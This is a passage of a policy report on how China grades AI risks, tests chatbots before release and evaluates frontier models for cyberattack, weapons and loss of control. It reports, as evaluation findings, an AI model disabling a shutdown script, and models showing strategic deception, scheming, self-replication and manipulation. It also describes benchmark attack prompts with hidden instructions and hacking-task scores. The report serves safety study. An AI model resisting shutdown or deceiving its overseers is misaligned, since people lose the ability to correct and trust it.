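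#### The strictest grade prevails

Using the highest level as the overall grade makes sense for severe risks, because an average would obscure a terrible risk among four mild ones.

It also makes mistakes more likely to raise the overall grade than to lower it. Suppose that all five domains should be graded moderate, and that an assessor has an independent 10 percent chance of marking each one a level too high. The chance that the application's grade is too high is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. The grade would be too low only if the assessor marked all five domains too low. With the same 10 percent chance of error in that direction, this would happen about once in 100,000 assessments.

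That protection disappears if the mistakes aren't independent. Under the draft, the company does the grading, and a company that wants a low grade has a reason to mark all five domains down together.

#### How a low likelihood can hide a severe risk

The strictest-grade rule applies only after the assessor has combined likelihood and severity for each risk, so it can't rescue a severe risk that got a low level because it seemed unlikely. A standard way to combine the two is to multiply them:

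expected harm = probability × size of the harm

On this measure, a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100,000, because both have an expected toll of ten deaths. If the assessor instead puts the rarer accident at 1 in 100,000, its expected toll drops to one death. Engineers can often support an estimate like 1 in 10 with records of past failures. No such records exist for AI accidents that have never happened, so the result depends most on the probability, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

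This has already affected how Chinese experts rank loss of control. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over very advanced AI. The think tank still gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A company that reasoned the same way under the draft standard could give its application a modest risk grade.

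None of the draft's five domains is specifically for weapons or loss of control. The domains resemble the groups of application risks in version 1.0, where TC260 put weapons under real-world risks and loss of control under ethics. If the draft keeps that arrangement, an assessor would look for loss of control in the same domain as discrimination.

#### When the comments close

Both China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry that tracks the draft, give September 13, 2027 as the last day for comments. The year should probably be 2026, because September 13, 2026 was exactly 60 days after the release, and 60 days is a normal comment period for a Chinese national standard. The 2027 date would make the comment period almost 14 months, which China Briefing called unusually long and attributed to the committee's wish for more input from industry. If 2026 is right, the comments have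 already closed and TC260 could finish the standard much sooner than companies expect.

#### What a high grade would lead to

The final standard will probably be a recommended one, so a top grade alone would not require a company to stop, report or change anything. The laws behind the standard do carry penalties. For example, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of its yearly turnover for mishandling personal information, but not for the grade its application received.

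China Briefing expects that the grades may later lay the groundwork for stricter filing, assessment or licensing of riskier applications, and that state-owned companies may require conformity in their tenders before any law does. TC260 is already recruiting people to write sector documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. Frontier model training is not on that list, so the first duties are likely to concern banks and hospitals.

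### Grades for incidents that have already happened

TC260 has a separate scale for AI emergencies. Its practice guide of September 22, 2025 covers three types of incident, according to AI Safety in China: harmful or illegal content, data leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks on AI systems. The company weighs the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society, and then picks one of four levels. Level 1 is the worst here:

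- Level 1 (especially major), such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security
- Level 2 (major), such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data
- Level 3 (significant)
- Level 4 (general)

The examples are useful, but they don't set exact boundaries. For instance, the newsletter doesn't give the number of leaked records that makes a leak a "mass" leak.

The guide gives more definite instructions than the risk frameworks do. A company should prepare a response team and run drills, then monitor its model's inputs, outputs and parameters. When an incident occurs, the company should grade it, activate its response plan and contain the damage, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model. It should notify regulators of significant incidents and afterwards review what went wrong.

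Suspension is a real but narrow halt. The company itself would stop a service that customers already use, after the harm had started, but this wouldn't stop the training of its next model. A practice guide can't oblige a company to do any of this, though laws may. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to report security incidents.

TC260 wrote the guide mainly for familiar problems. An AI system that shares hacking techniques counts as a content incident, but AI Safety in China found no reference to other kinds of dangerous misuse or to loss of control. A year later, in version 3.0, TC260 described a model disabling a shutdown script. A company whose model did this would have trouble finding the right incident type in the guide, let alone the right level.

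### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law is the only national law in this group of documents. China revised it on October 28, 2025, for the first time since it took effect in 2017, and added Article 20 on AI. Under this article, the state is to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight.

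The article has no grades or thresholds and gives developers no new duties. It tells the state to strengthen risk evaluation but doesn't say how strong that evaluation has to be. It is part of a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China describes it mainly as a policy signal. An official who wanted to propose compulsory testing could now cite this law, which is a better starting point than a technical guide.

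### Would numbers make the grades better?

The first argument for grading risks in words is that AI changes quickly, so a number such as the American threshold of 10^26 operations can become outdated. Chinese regulators face the same dilemma over timing as California's legislators did. 郭 and 冯 (2026) warn in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, an article about AI in Chinese schools, that rules set too early or too strictly can stifle innovation. TC260 can revise a description in next year's framework without waiting for a new law.

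Some of the risks also have no obvious unit. Nobody knows how to measure the water plant staff's lost skills in the same unit as poisoned residents, and a purely numerical scale might leave the lost skills out. Grades based on the scenario can also distinguish a model used as a writing assistant from the same model running a chemical plant, which a compute threshold can't do.

These are good reasons to use words for sorting thousands of ordinary applications, but weaker ones for the few risks that might require someone to stop a project. A company that stands to lose a year's revenue will contest the word "serious", and an official without a number will find it hard to insist. 郭 and 冯 support flexible regulation, but even they want different risk thresholds and entry standards for different situations in schools.

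Chinese researchers have proposed more quantitative methods. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026) criticised existing schemes for grading language model risks as fragmented. Their method sorts risks into high, medium and low with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring system from software security. The original DREAD scores a flaw separately on the damage it does, how reliably an attack works, how easy the attack is, how many users it affects and how easily attackers can find the flaw. The final score is usually the average of these five.

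Scores like these are still judgements, and 贾 and colleagues rely on AI systems and human experts to make them together. The scores let two assessors see exactly where they disagree, but averaging them can hide one very high score. Under the original DREAD, a flaw with 10 out of 10 for damage and 2 for each of the other four qualities would score only 3.6. TC260's strictest-grade rule handles such cases better, and a numerical scheme for catastrophic risks would do well to keep it.

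China already has a scale that defines nearly the same terms with numbers. The State Council's 2007 regulation on workplace accidents has four levels, with the same Chinese names that officials use for other emergencies. An accident is in the top level if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100, or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan. The second level starts at 10 deaths and the third at three. The level also determines who investigates, from the county government for the lowest to the State Council for the highest. Inspectors apply this scale after an accident, when they can count the deaths, whereas an AI grade has to be a forecast. TC260 could still use the figures to define severity. Assessors would then agree on what an extremely serious outcome is and would only have to debate how likely it is.

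## What must a Chinese AI service pass before release, and does the test cover catastrophic harm?

China sets no numbers for its risk grades, but it sets many for the test an AI service must pass before release. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must show, among other things, that at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a set of risky questions are acceptable. The test is mainly about political and social content. None of the 31 risks it covers is specifically about weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

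### Which services have to file

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. It applies to providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The CAC issued the measures with six other departments.

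The Measures don't define the quoted phrase. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found that the phrase generally covers any generative AI product open to the public. Regulators may also apply it to some products meant only for businesses.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under the Measures, a laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and let its own staff use it without filing anything. A service that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad is also outside the rules.

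Services covered by the rules must go through one of two procedures. The first is filing with the national CAC, which usually applies to a company's own model. The second is registration with the local cyberspace office, which applies to an application that only calls an already filed model. Companies that add AI to their customer service or marketing often give too little thought to whether they can launch straight away, according to *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026).

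The Measures do not explicitly forbid a launch before approval, and their penalties come after launch. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider, or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC asks other agencies to take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking it.

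### What the test consists of

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003, first set out the details of the security assessment, which Article 17 doesn't describe. The recommended national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), succeeded it and has been in force since November 1, 2025. The main figures are the same in both.

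Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. The company builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it uses to filter training data and check answers, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Some of the groups have a minimum for each risk:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 200 | 50 |
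| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine or finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | No minimum | 20 |

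These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to fill the rest. It should update the keywords every week and the questions every month.

The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, heroic martyrs, gender and health, so a model can't pass by refusing every question that mentions Chinese history.

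The assessor then draws samples and compares the results with these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
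| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The company must also check each source of training data and leave out any source where more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The Standardization Administration of China put the 90 percent pass mark and the 5 percent limit on data sources in the main text of the 2025 standard. The other pass marks and sample sizes have less force because they are in an appendix "for reference".

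Under the 2024 document, the company could run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did the work itself, its legal representative, its head of safety assessment and its head of legal review had to sign the report. The report could conclude that the company had only "partially" met the requirements, as long as it explained each shortfall. TC260 therefore left the regulator to decide whether to refuse a company that missed a pass mark.

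### Do any of the 31 risks cover weapons, cyberattack or loss of control?

None of them does so by name. The closest are endangering national security, promoting terrorism, endangering another person's health, and "other content prohibited by laws". An assessor could use one of these to reject an answer that explained how to make a nerve agent. But the company writes the questions, so it could make all 50 on national security about military secrets and never ask about nerve agents.

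The test covers loss of control even less well, because it assesses single answers. A model working as an agent could disable its own shutdown script without writing a forbidden sentence. On cybersecurity, the 2025 standard requires the provider to look for backdoors in its model and watch for attacks on it, but not to test whether the model can attack anyone else.

In 2024 TC260 did mention these dangers outside the list, in a general clause that told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use for writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The clause had no test questions or pass mark. The 2025 standard has no equivalent clause, so the document that companies use for filing no longer mentions these dangers. The omission doesn't prove that officials had lost interest, since TC260 had by then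 taken up the same dangers in its first safety framework. Chinese laboratories do evaluate frontier risks, but neither document requires a company to use such an evaluation, and the five risk levels play no part in the pass marks.

### What a 90 percent pass mark allows

If an assessor samples 1,000 answers, the model passes when at least 900 are acceptable. The pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk, so the 100 bad answers allowed can all concern the same few subjects.

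Suppose TC260 added help with chemical weapons as a 32nd risk, with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave working instructions in response to all of those questions, and answered everything else acceptably, would score 97.5 percent and pass easily. It could also fail every question on three more risks of the same size and still score about 90 percent.

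For content control, an average like this is more sensible than it looks. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a model that fails a tenth of them will do much better in ordinary use. If one ordinary question in 1,000 is as provocative as the test questions, and the model answers a tenth of these provocative questions badly, only one answer in 10,000 is bad. The 90 percent figure also applies to the model's raw output, before keyword filters and other checks remove some of the bad answers. Most importantly, the harm from insulting or false answers mostly grows in proportion to their number, which an average measures well.

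Instructions for a weapon are different because one complete answer may be enough to cause harm. The user can save and share it, and the provider can't undo the harm by improving the model later.

The refusal test is stricter but has the same problem. A model that refuses 95 percent of 300 forbidden questions has answered 15 of them. If each attempt at a dangerous question had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who tried 14 times would have about a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.95^14) of getting an answer. In 2024 TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row. This would cut the chance to about 14 percent, though a determined user can open another account. The 2025 standard lets each provider decide how many attempts to allow.

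A pass mark of 100 percent would not fully solve this. If a model gave no dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, the assessor could say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.3 percent. Ten thousand dangerous requests could then still produce up to about 30 dangerous answers. The Chinese test has no capability threshold, which would make more sense for weapons because a model without the dangerous ability can't give a working answer.

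### How filing works in practice

Bit Wise found two filing procedures running side by side, an older one for algorithms that is largely a formality and a newer one for large models that involves real testing. For large models, the company submits its self-assessment, keyword list, test questions, user agreement and rules for labelling training data. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If they don't like how it behaves, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

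It is less clear who does the testing. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced it to other organisations, but Bit Wise couldn't find out which ones. Accounts also differ on whether provincial offices run their own tests or only pass documents to the national office. Marketing-Interactive, citing a 2024 Financial Times report, described local officials asking a wide range of questions, mostly about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*.

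Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many companies only needed to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on the most important point, that regulators get access before launch and can keep a product offline.

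The CAC had accepted 190 filings by August 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, the total was 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally, according to the CAC's notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Very few of these services can be based on a new frontier model, so most of the regulators' work is on ordinary products.

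### Refusals and penalties

The CAC publishes successful filings but not failed ones, so there is no official count of refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass can change its model and try again. But an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first round for unknown reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting".

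Regulators act against services that skip the process. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI abuses, including failure to file or register models (经济日报, *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象*, 2026). In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products (崔, *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了*, 2026). That total combines several kinds of violation, so the number punished for not filing could be much smaller.

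The large companies have faced milder measures. In the second phase, the CAC told the operators of four leading Chinese chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, to check their own services and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that three platforms received inquiries, correction orders or warnings in a separate case about labels on AI-generated content. None of these cases concerned weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

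The police have also inspected services that had already filed. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported its findings in *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a notice that the news site 每经网 carried on December 6. It found that most operators were still focused on reducing wrong outputs and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data. The bureau also warned that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, and that companies building on a filed model still need their own registration and assessment.

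Outsiders can't easily check how well the filed models did on safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may well have run more tests privately, including for their filings.

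### Could the system cover severe risks?

There is a good argument that China's pre-release test could cover catastrophic harm. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) summarizes it. Chinese officials already test models before launch and can delay them, which no American agency has a standing legal power to do. Companies are used to submitting documents and retraining models that officials reject. Bit Wise suggested that this kind of licensing system might become a powerful tool for governing future frontier risks.

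TC260 could fairly easily add questions about weapons and malware to the test, with a separate pass mark so that good answers on other subjects couldn't make up for a failure on these. The regulator might not have to wait for a new standard, since its procedures are informal and have changed often. Adding a test of dangerous capabilities would be harder, because someone would have to build it, and the officials who now judge political answers would need help from biologists and security researchers.

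A larger problem is that the duty to test starts only when a company wants to offer a service to the public. Well before that, a model can be stolen, break out of a test environment or help to build a more dangerous model. ChinaTalk noted that the registry does not cover internal use, non-public research such as military work, or overseas operations, and that it generally does not show version updates. The 2025 standard calls for companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but a much more capable version might reach the public without another official test.

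People who download an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals and run it without the provider's keyword filters or monitoring staff. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as providing a service under the Measures. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports warnings from analysts that Chinese regulators may soon change their approach to such models. A stricter approach would be a major disadvantage for China, because open weights have helped its companies win users around the world.

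The CAC would also need more capacity. It was already struggling with the volume of filings in 2024, when it had accepted fewer than a sixth of today's total. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering sorting models by risk, so that only some would go through the thorough procedure. This would make tests for severe risks much more practical, since a few specialists could spend weeks on each of the most capable models. The CAC would first need a way to choose those models, such as a compute threshold.

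## Who tests frontier models in China, and on whose authority?

Several Chinese organisations test AI models for severe risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. None of them is publicly known to have the legal power to demand an unreleased model, or to block one that performs badly. The CAC can keep a service offline, but its release test mainly covers political and social content. The organisations with the most relevant expertise can publish a worrying result, but the developer decides what to do about it.

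| Organisation | Parent or backer | Main role | Tests frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's AI safety working group (WG9) | National standards system, close to the CAC | Writes standards | No |
| China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Central leadership; ministry not stated | Tests IT products, certifies security firms | No published tests known |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of institutes with government support | Speaks for China abroad | No, but some members do |
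| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT | Runs the AI Safety Benchmark | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-supported research institute | Builds and evaluates models | Yes |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Monitors risk across developers | Yes |

### Bodies that set standards, certify firms or represent China

TC260 set up WG9 on March 20, 2026. Until then, a group that also dealt with subjects such as quantum computing had handled most of TC260's AI safety work. According to AI Safety in China, the chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the security evaluation center, the national cyber emergency team (CNCERT) and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so most of the country's official testers now write standards together.

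At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. A few days later, TC260 published more ordinary priorities, including the grading of AI applications, companion chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. None of TC260's priorities is specifically about weapons, and agent safety comes closest to loss of control. TC260 has since published a 90-page report on agent safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

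The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center has a broader formal mandate. In its *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* (2026), a guide for security firms, it says that it is the national authority for evaluating information security and that the central leadership has authorised it to analyse vulnerabilities and test IT products and systems, which could plausibly include AI models. But the AI certificate that the guide introduces is for firms that sell AI security services. A firm applying for the lowest of five levels needs at least four registered security professionals and pays 36,000 yuan (about $5,000). Assessors read the firm's documents, interview its staff and watch it use its tools, but they don't test whether any model can help build a weapon.

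The guide names no parent ministry for the center. Western security researchers have long linked it to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. If they are right, the center may do classified work on AI models, as the NSA does.

CnAISDA, which China presents abroad as its counterpart to the American and British AI institutes, debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it does not test models itself. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the government didn't have to choose among them. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China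 Serious About AI Safety?*. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks, but other institutions would have to set the thresholds and run the tests.

### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT runs the most regular public series of safety tests in China. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with the AI Industry Alliance, a group of companies and institutes that works closely with CAICT. In its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT counts more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, such as prompts that contain hidden instructions.

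On February 10, 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark, which adds a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The new category brings the benchmark much closer to the risks in TC260's frameworks, but CAICT has been slower to test for them. AI Safety in China noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. The year's first results covered agents that run on devices such as phones. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks.

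CAICT is probably also the state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. AI Safety in China reported that this think tank had tested coding models, and CAICT tested coding models in 2025. If they are the same organization, that ranking may help explain why the new category is moving slowly.

#### Who takes part, and what the public learns

Companies register for CAICT's test rounds. CAICT then runs the tests, issues certificates and publishes results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). A developer that expects to do badly can presumably choose not to register.

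Most of the published results don't identify the models, which makes them less useful to businesses choosing one. For example, CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output three times as often under attack.

CAICT was more open about which companies' models it covered in July 2025, when it published test results for 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It graded one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT's dataset for such tests has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, and many of the items are malicious instructions built around real code. A Chinese government institute can therefore grade named companies' models on a security risk, but these grades didn't oblige the developers of the two high-risk models to withdraw or repair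 them.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further than CAICT by publishing the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which connects test results to specific actions, including a halt to development.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already used the idea of a yellow line. It proposed that safety and capability should improve at the same pace, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph of the two. A red line marks an unacceptable danger, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model's capabilities are approaching it. Models below the yellow line need only basic tests, while those above it need stricter safeguards and stronger evidence that they are safe.

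The 2025 framework sets the lines by examining how a particular harm could happen. Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describes an analysis with three parts:

- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and what it can reach;
- the threat source, meaning who or what would cause the harm;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model must be able to do.

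The red line is an unacceptable outcome, and the yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that combines the three parts and could contribute to that outcome.

As an invented example, suppose the unacceptable outcome is an attack that cuts off power to a large region. The threat source is a criminal gang with little technical skill, the environment is an AI agent with hacking tools and internet access, and the enabling capability is breaking into several defended machines in a row without help. If a tester finds that the model has this capability, the scenario becomes realistic and the model crosses the yellow line. The red line would require stronger evidence that the model could cause the power cut. A model with the same skill but no internet access might stay below the yellow line, because one part of the scenario is missing.

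The two lines create three zones:

| Zone | Position | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Above the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately mitigated |

This framework is better suited than TC260's five grades to stopping a project because of a test result, since it specifies the consequence in advance and covers models still in development, which China's release rules don't. But under its wording for the red zone, a developer could suspend deployment, keep training the model and still say that it had followed the framework. The framework also has no legal force, so a halt depends on the developer agreeing that its model is in the red zone.

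The method can also miss threats that testers don't imagine, because its lines depend on the scenarios they describe. If the gang finds a route to the power grid that nobody described, a model could help it without crossing any line.

### What the laboratory found in 2025

For its first report, the laboratory tested 18 models that were available by July 10, 2025. Five were closed American models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 13 had open weights, and eight of those were Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The laboratory ran some of its tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

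| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
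| Collusion between agents | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory didn't assign collusion a zone because collusion depends on how several AI agents interact, which the laboratory couldn't assess from one model's capability alone.

The biological and chemical result is the hardest to act on. The laboratory tested models' ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, their knowledge of hazardous materials, and whether they refused dangerous questions. It said it would need to study the threats in more detail before making stronger claims. A careful developer would treat an uncertain result as yellow and add safeguards, but a less careful one could wait for proof. Any threshold for weapons will need a rule for such cases, because tests that stop short of making a weapon will often leave some doubt.

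If the laboratory's persuasion result was right, most of the models already on the market needed stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but the laboratory had no power to make their developers adopt either.

### Version 1.5 and its hacking scores

The laboratory updated its report in February 2026. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models, eight of them Chinese, from a wider range of developers that includes Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent. The laboratory again chose only models that were already available.

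Their main test of cyberattack, PACEbench, has 32 tasks in four groups. In 17 tasks the model must exploit one known flaw on one machine. Seven tasks involve several machines, most of them mixing vulnerable machines with harmless ones. In five tasks the model must use one machine as a stepping stone to reach the next. The last three place a firewall in front of the flaw. A model gets up to five attempts at each task, and the overall score is a weighted average:

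score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

A, B, C and D are the model's scores in the four groups, from 0 to 1. Six of the ten models with published scores show the range:

| Model | Single flaw (A) | Several machines (B) | Chained (C) | Defended (D) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
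| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| Grok 4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited ten of the 17 individual flaws. Every model did worse when it also had to work out which machines were vulnerable, and none completed the longest chained attack. Some of the best models broke into the first machine but failed to move on to the next. Liu and colleagues concluded that a model's success against a single target poorly predicts its performance in a realistic network.

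Grok 4 scored surprisingly low for a leading American model, below an open model with only 36 billion parameters. Refusals or a problem with the test setup might explain the low score better than a lack of skill.

The scores for defended targets are more troubling, because Liu and colleagues write that no model succeeded in any of these three tasks, but their table gives three models a score of 0.333. They may have given credit for partial progress. The score of 0.067 in group C also suggests this, since it is too small for five tasks that are each marked 0 or 1. Without the credit in group D, Claude's overall score would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's from 0.280 to about 0.21. The ranking of the ten models would stay the same, but a threshold at 0.25 would cover two models on the published scores and only one on the corrected ones. A regulator couldn't base a halt on such a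 score until the laboratory had settled how it marks the tasks.

The weighted average could also hide a dangerous skill. A model that got past all three firewalls but failed everything else would score 0.2, well below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate thresholds for each group would avoid this.

Outside hacking, Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too when only 1 to 5 percent of their training samples were flawed. They also studied agents that can pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools. Reminding these agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. A training method against manipulation did better, reducing how far models shifted their opinions under pressure by up to 62 percent.

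The summary table in the 2025 report assigned a zone to each risk except collusion. The corresponding table in version 1.5 has no zones, so it is harder to see which restrictions each of the newer models should face. The results have also aged quickly. Five months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 carried out a complete simulated attack in the joint British and American test. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't contradict the laboratory's finding, but it does suggest that reporting once or twice a year is too slow.

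### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI tries to solve this problem with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives each model a Risk Index for cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. The first edition appeared in 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index any model had reached rose over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biological risk, 17 percent for chemical risk and 50 percent for loss of control.

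A record of this kind tracks the riskiest model so far rather than the average, so it can only stay level or rise. Cyber risk still declined within the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families after an early peak. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low-risk in all four areas, although they were among the most capable available. The index must therefore give considerable weight to safeguards as well as capability.

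A developer could therefore bring its model back under a threshold on the index by training it to refuse more requests, even if it remained just as capable. That might be enough for a closed model, but it would be much less reassuring for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Safety in China reported that by August 12 the risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed what Concordia AI called a "key threshold". Version 2.0 may have introduced new tests, so some of the increase may not reflect a change in the models.

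Even a well-chosen threshold on this platform has no official effect, because Concordia AI is a private organisation and no known Chinese rule requires a developer to respond when its model crosses the threshold. Concordia AI is also not fully independent of developers. In November 2026 it published a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, which makes models that such a framework would cover. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from both organisations. Working with a developer probably makes the framework more practical, but someone outside both organisations should judge whether Z.ai follows it.

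### What the companies promised

The testers can't compel anyone, so much depends on what developers have voluntarily agreed to do. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that CAICT had drafted. The commitments cover risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories, according to CAICT's report.

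In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments, and CAICT published 43 examples of their practices. That is fewer than three per company on average, for six areas of commitment, and the companies presumably chose examples that made them look good. CAICT wrote that future tests and third-party work could help ensure the disclosures are true, which suggests that nobody was checking them systematically.

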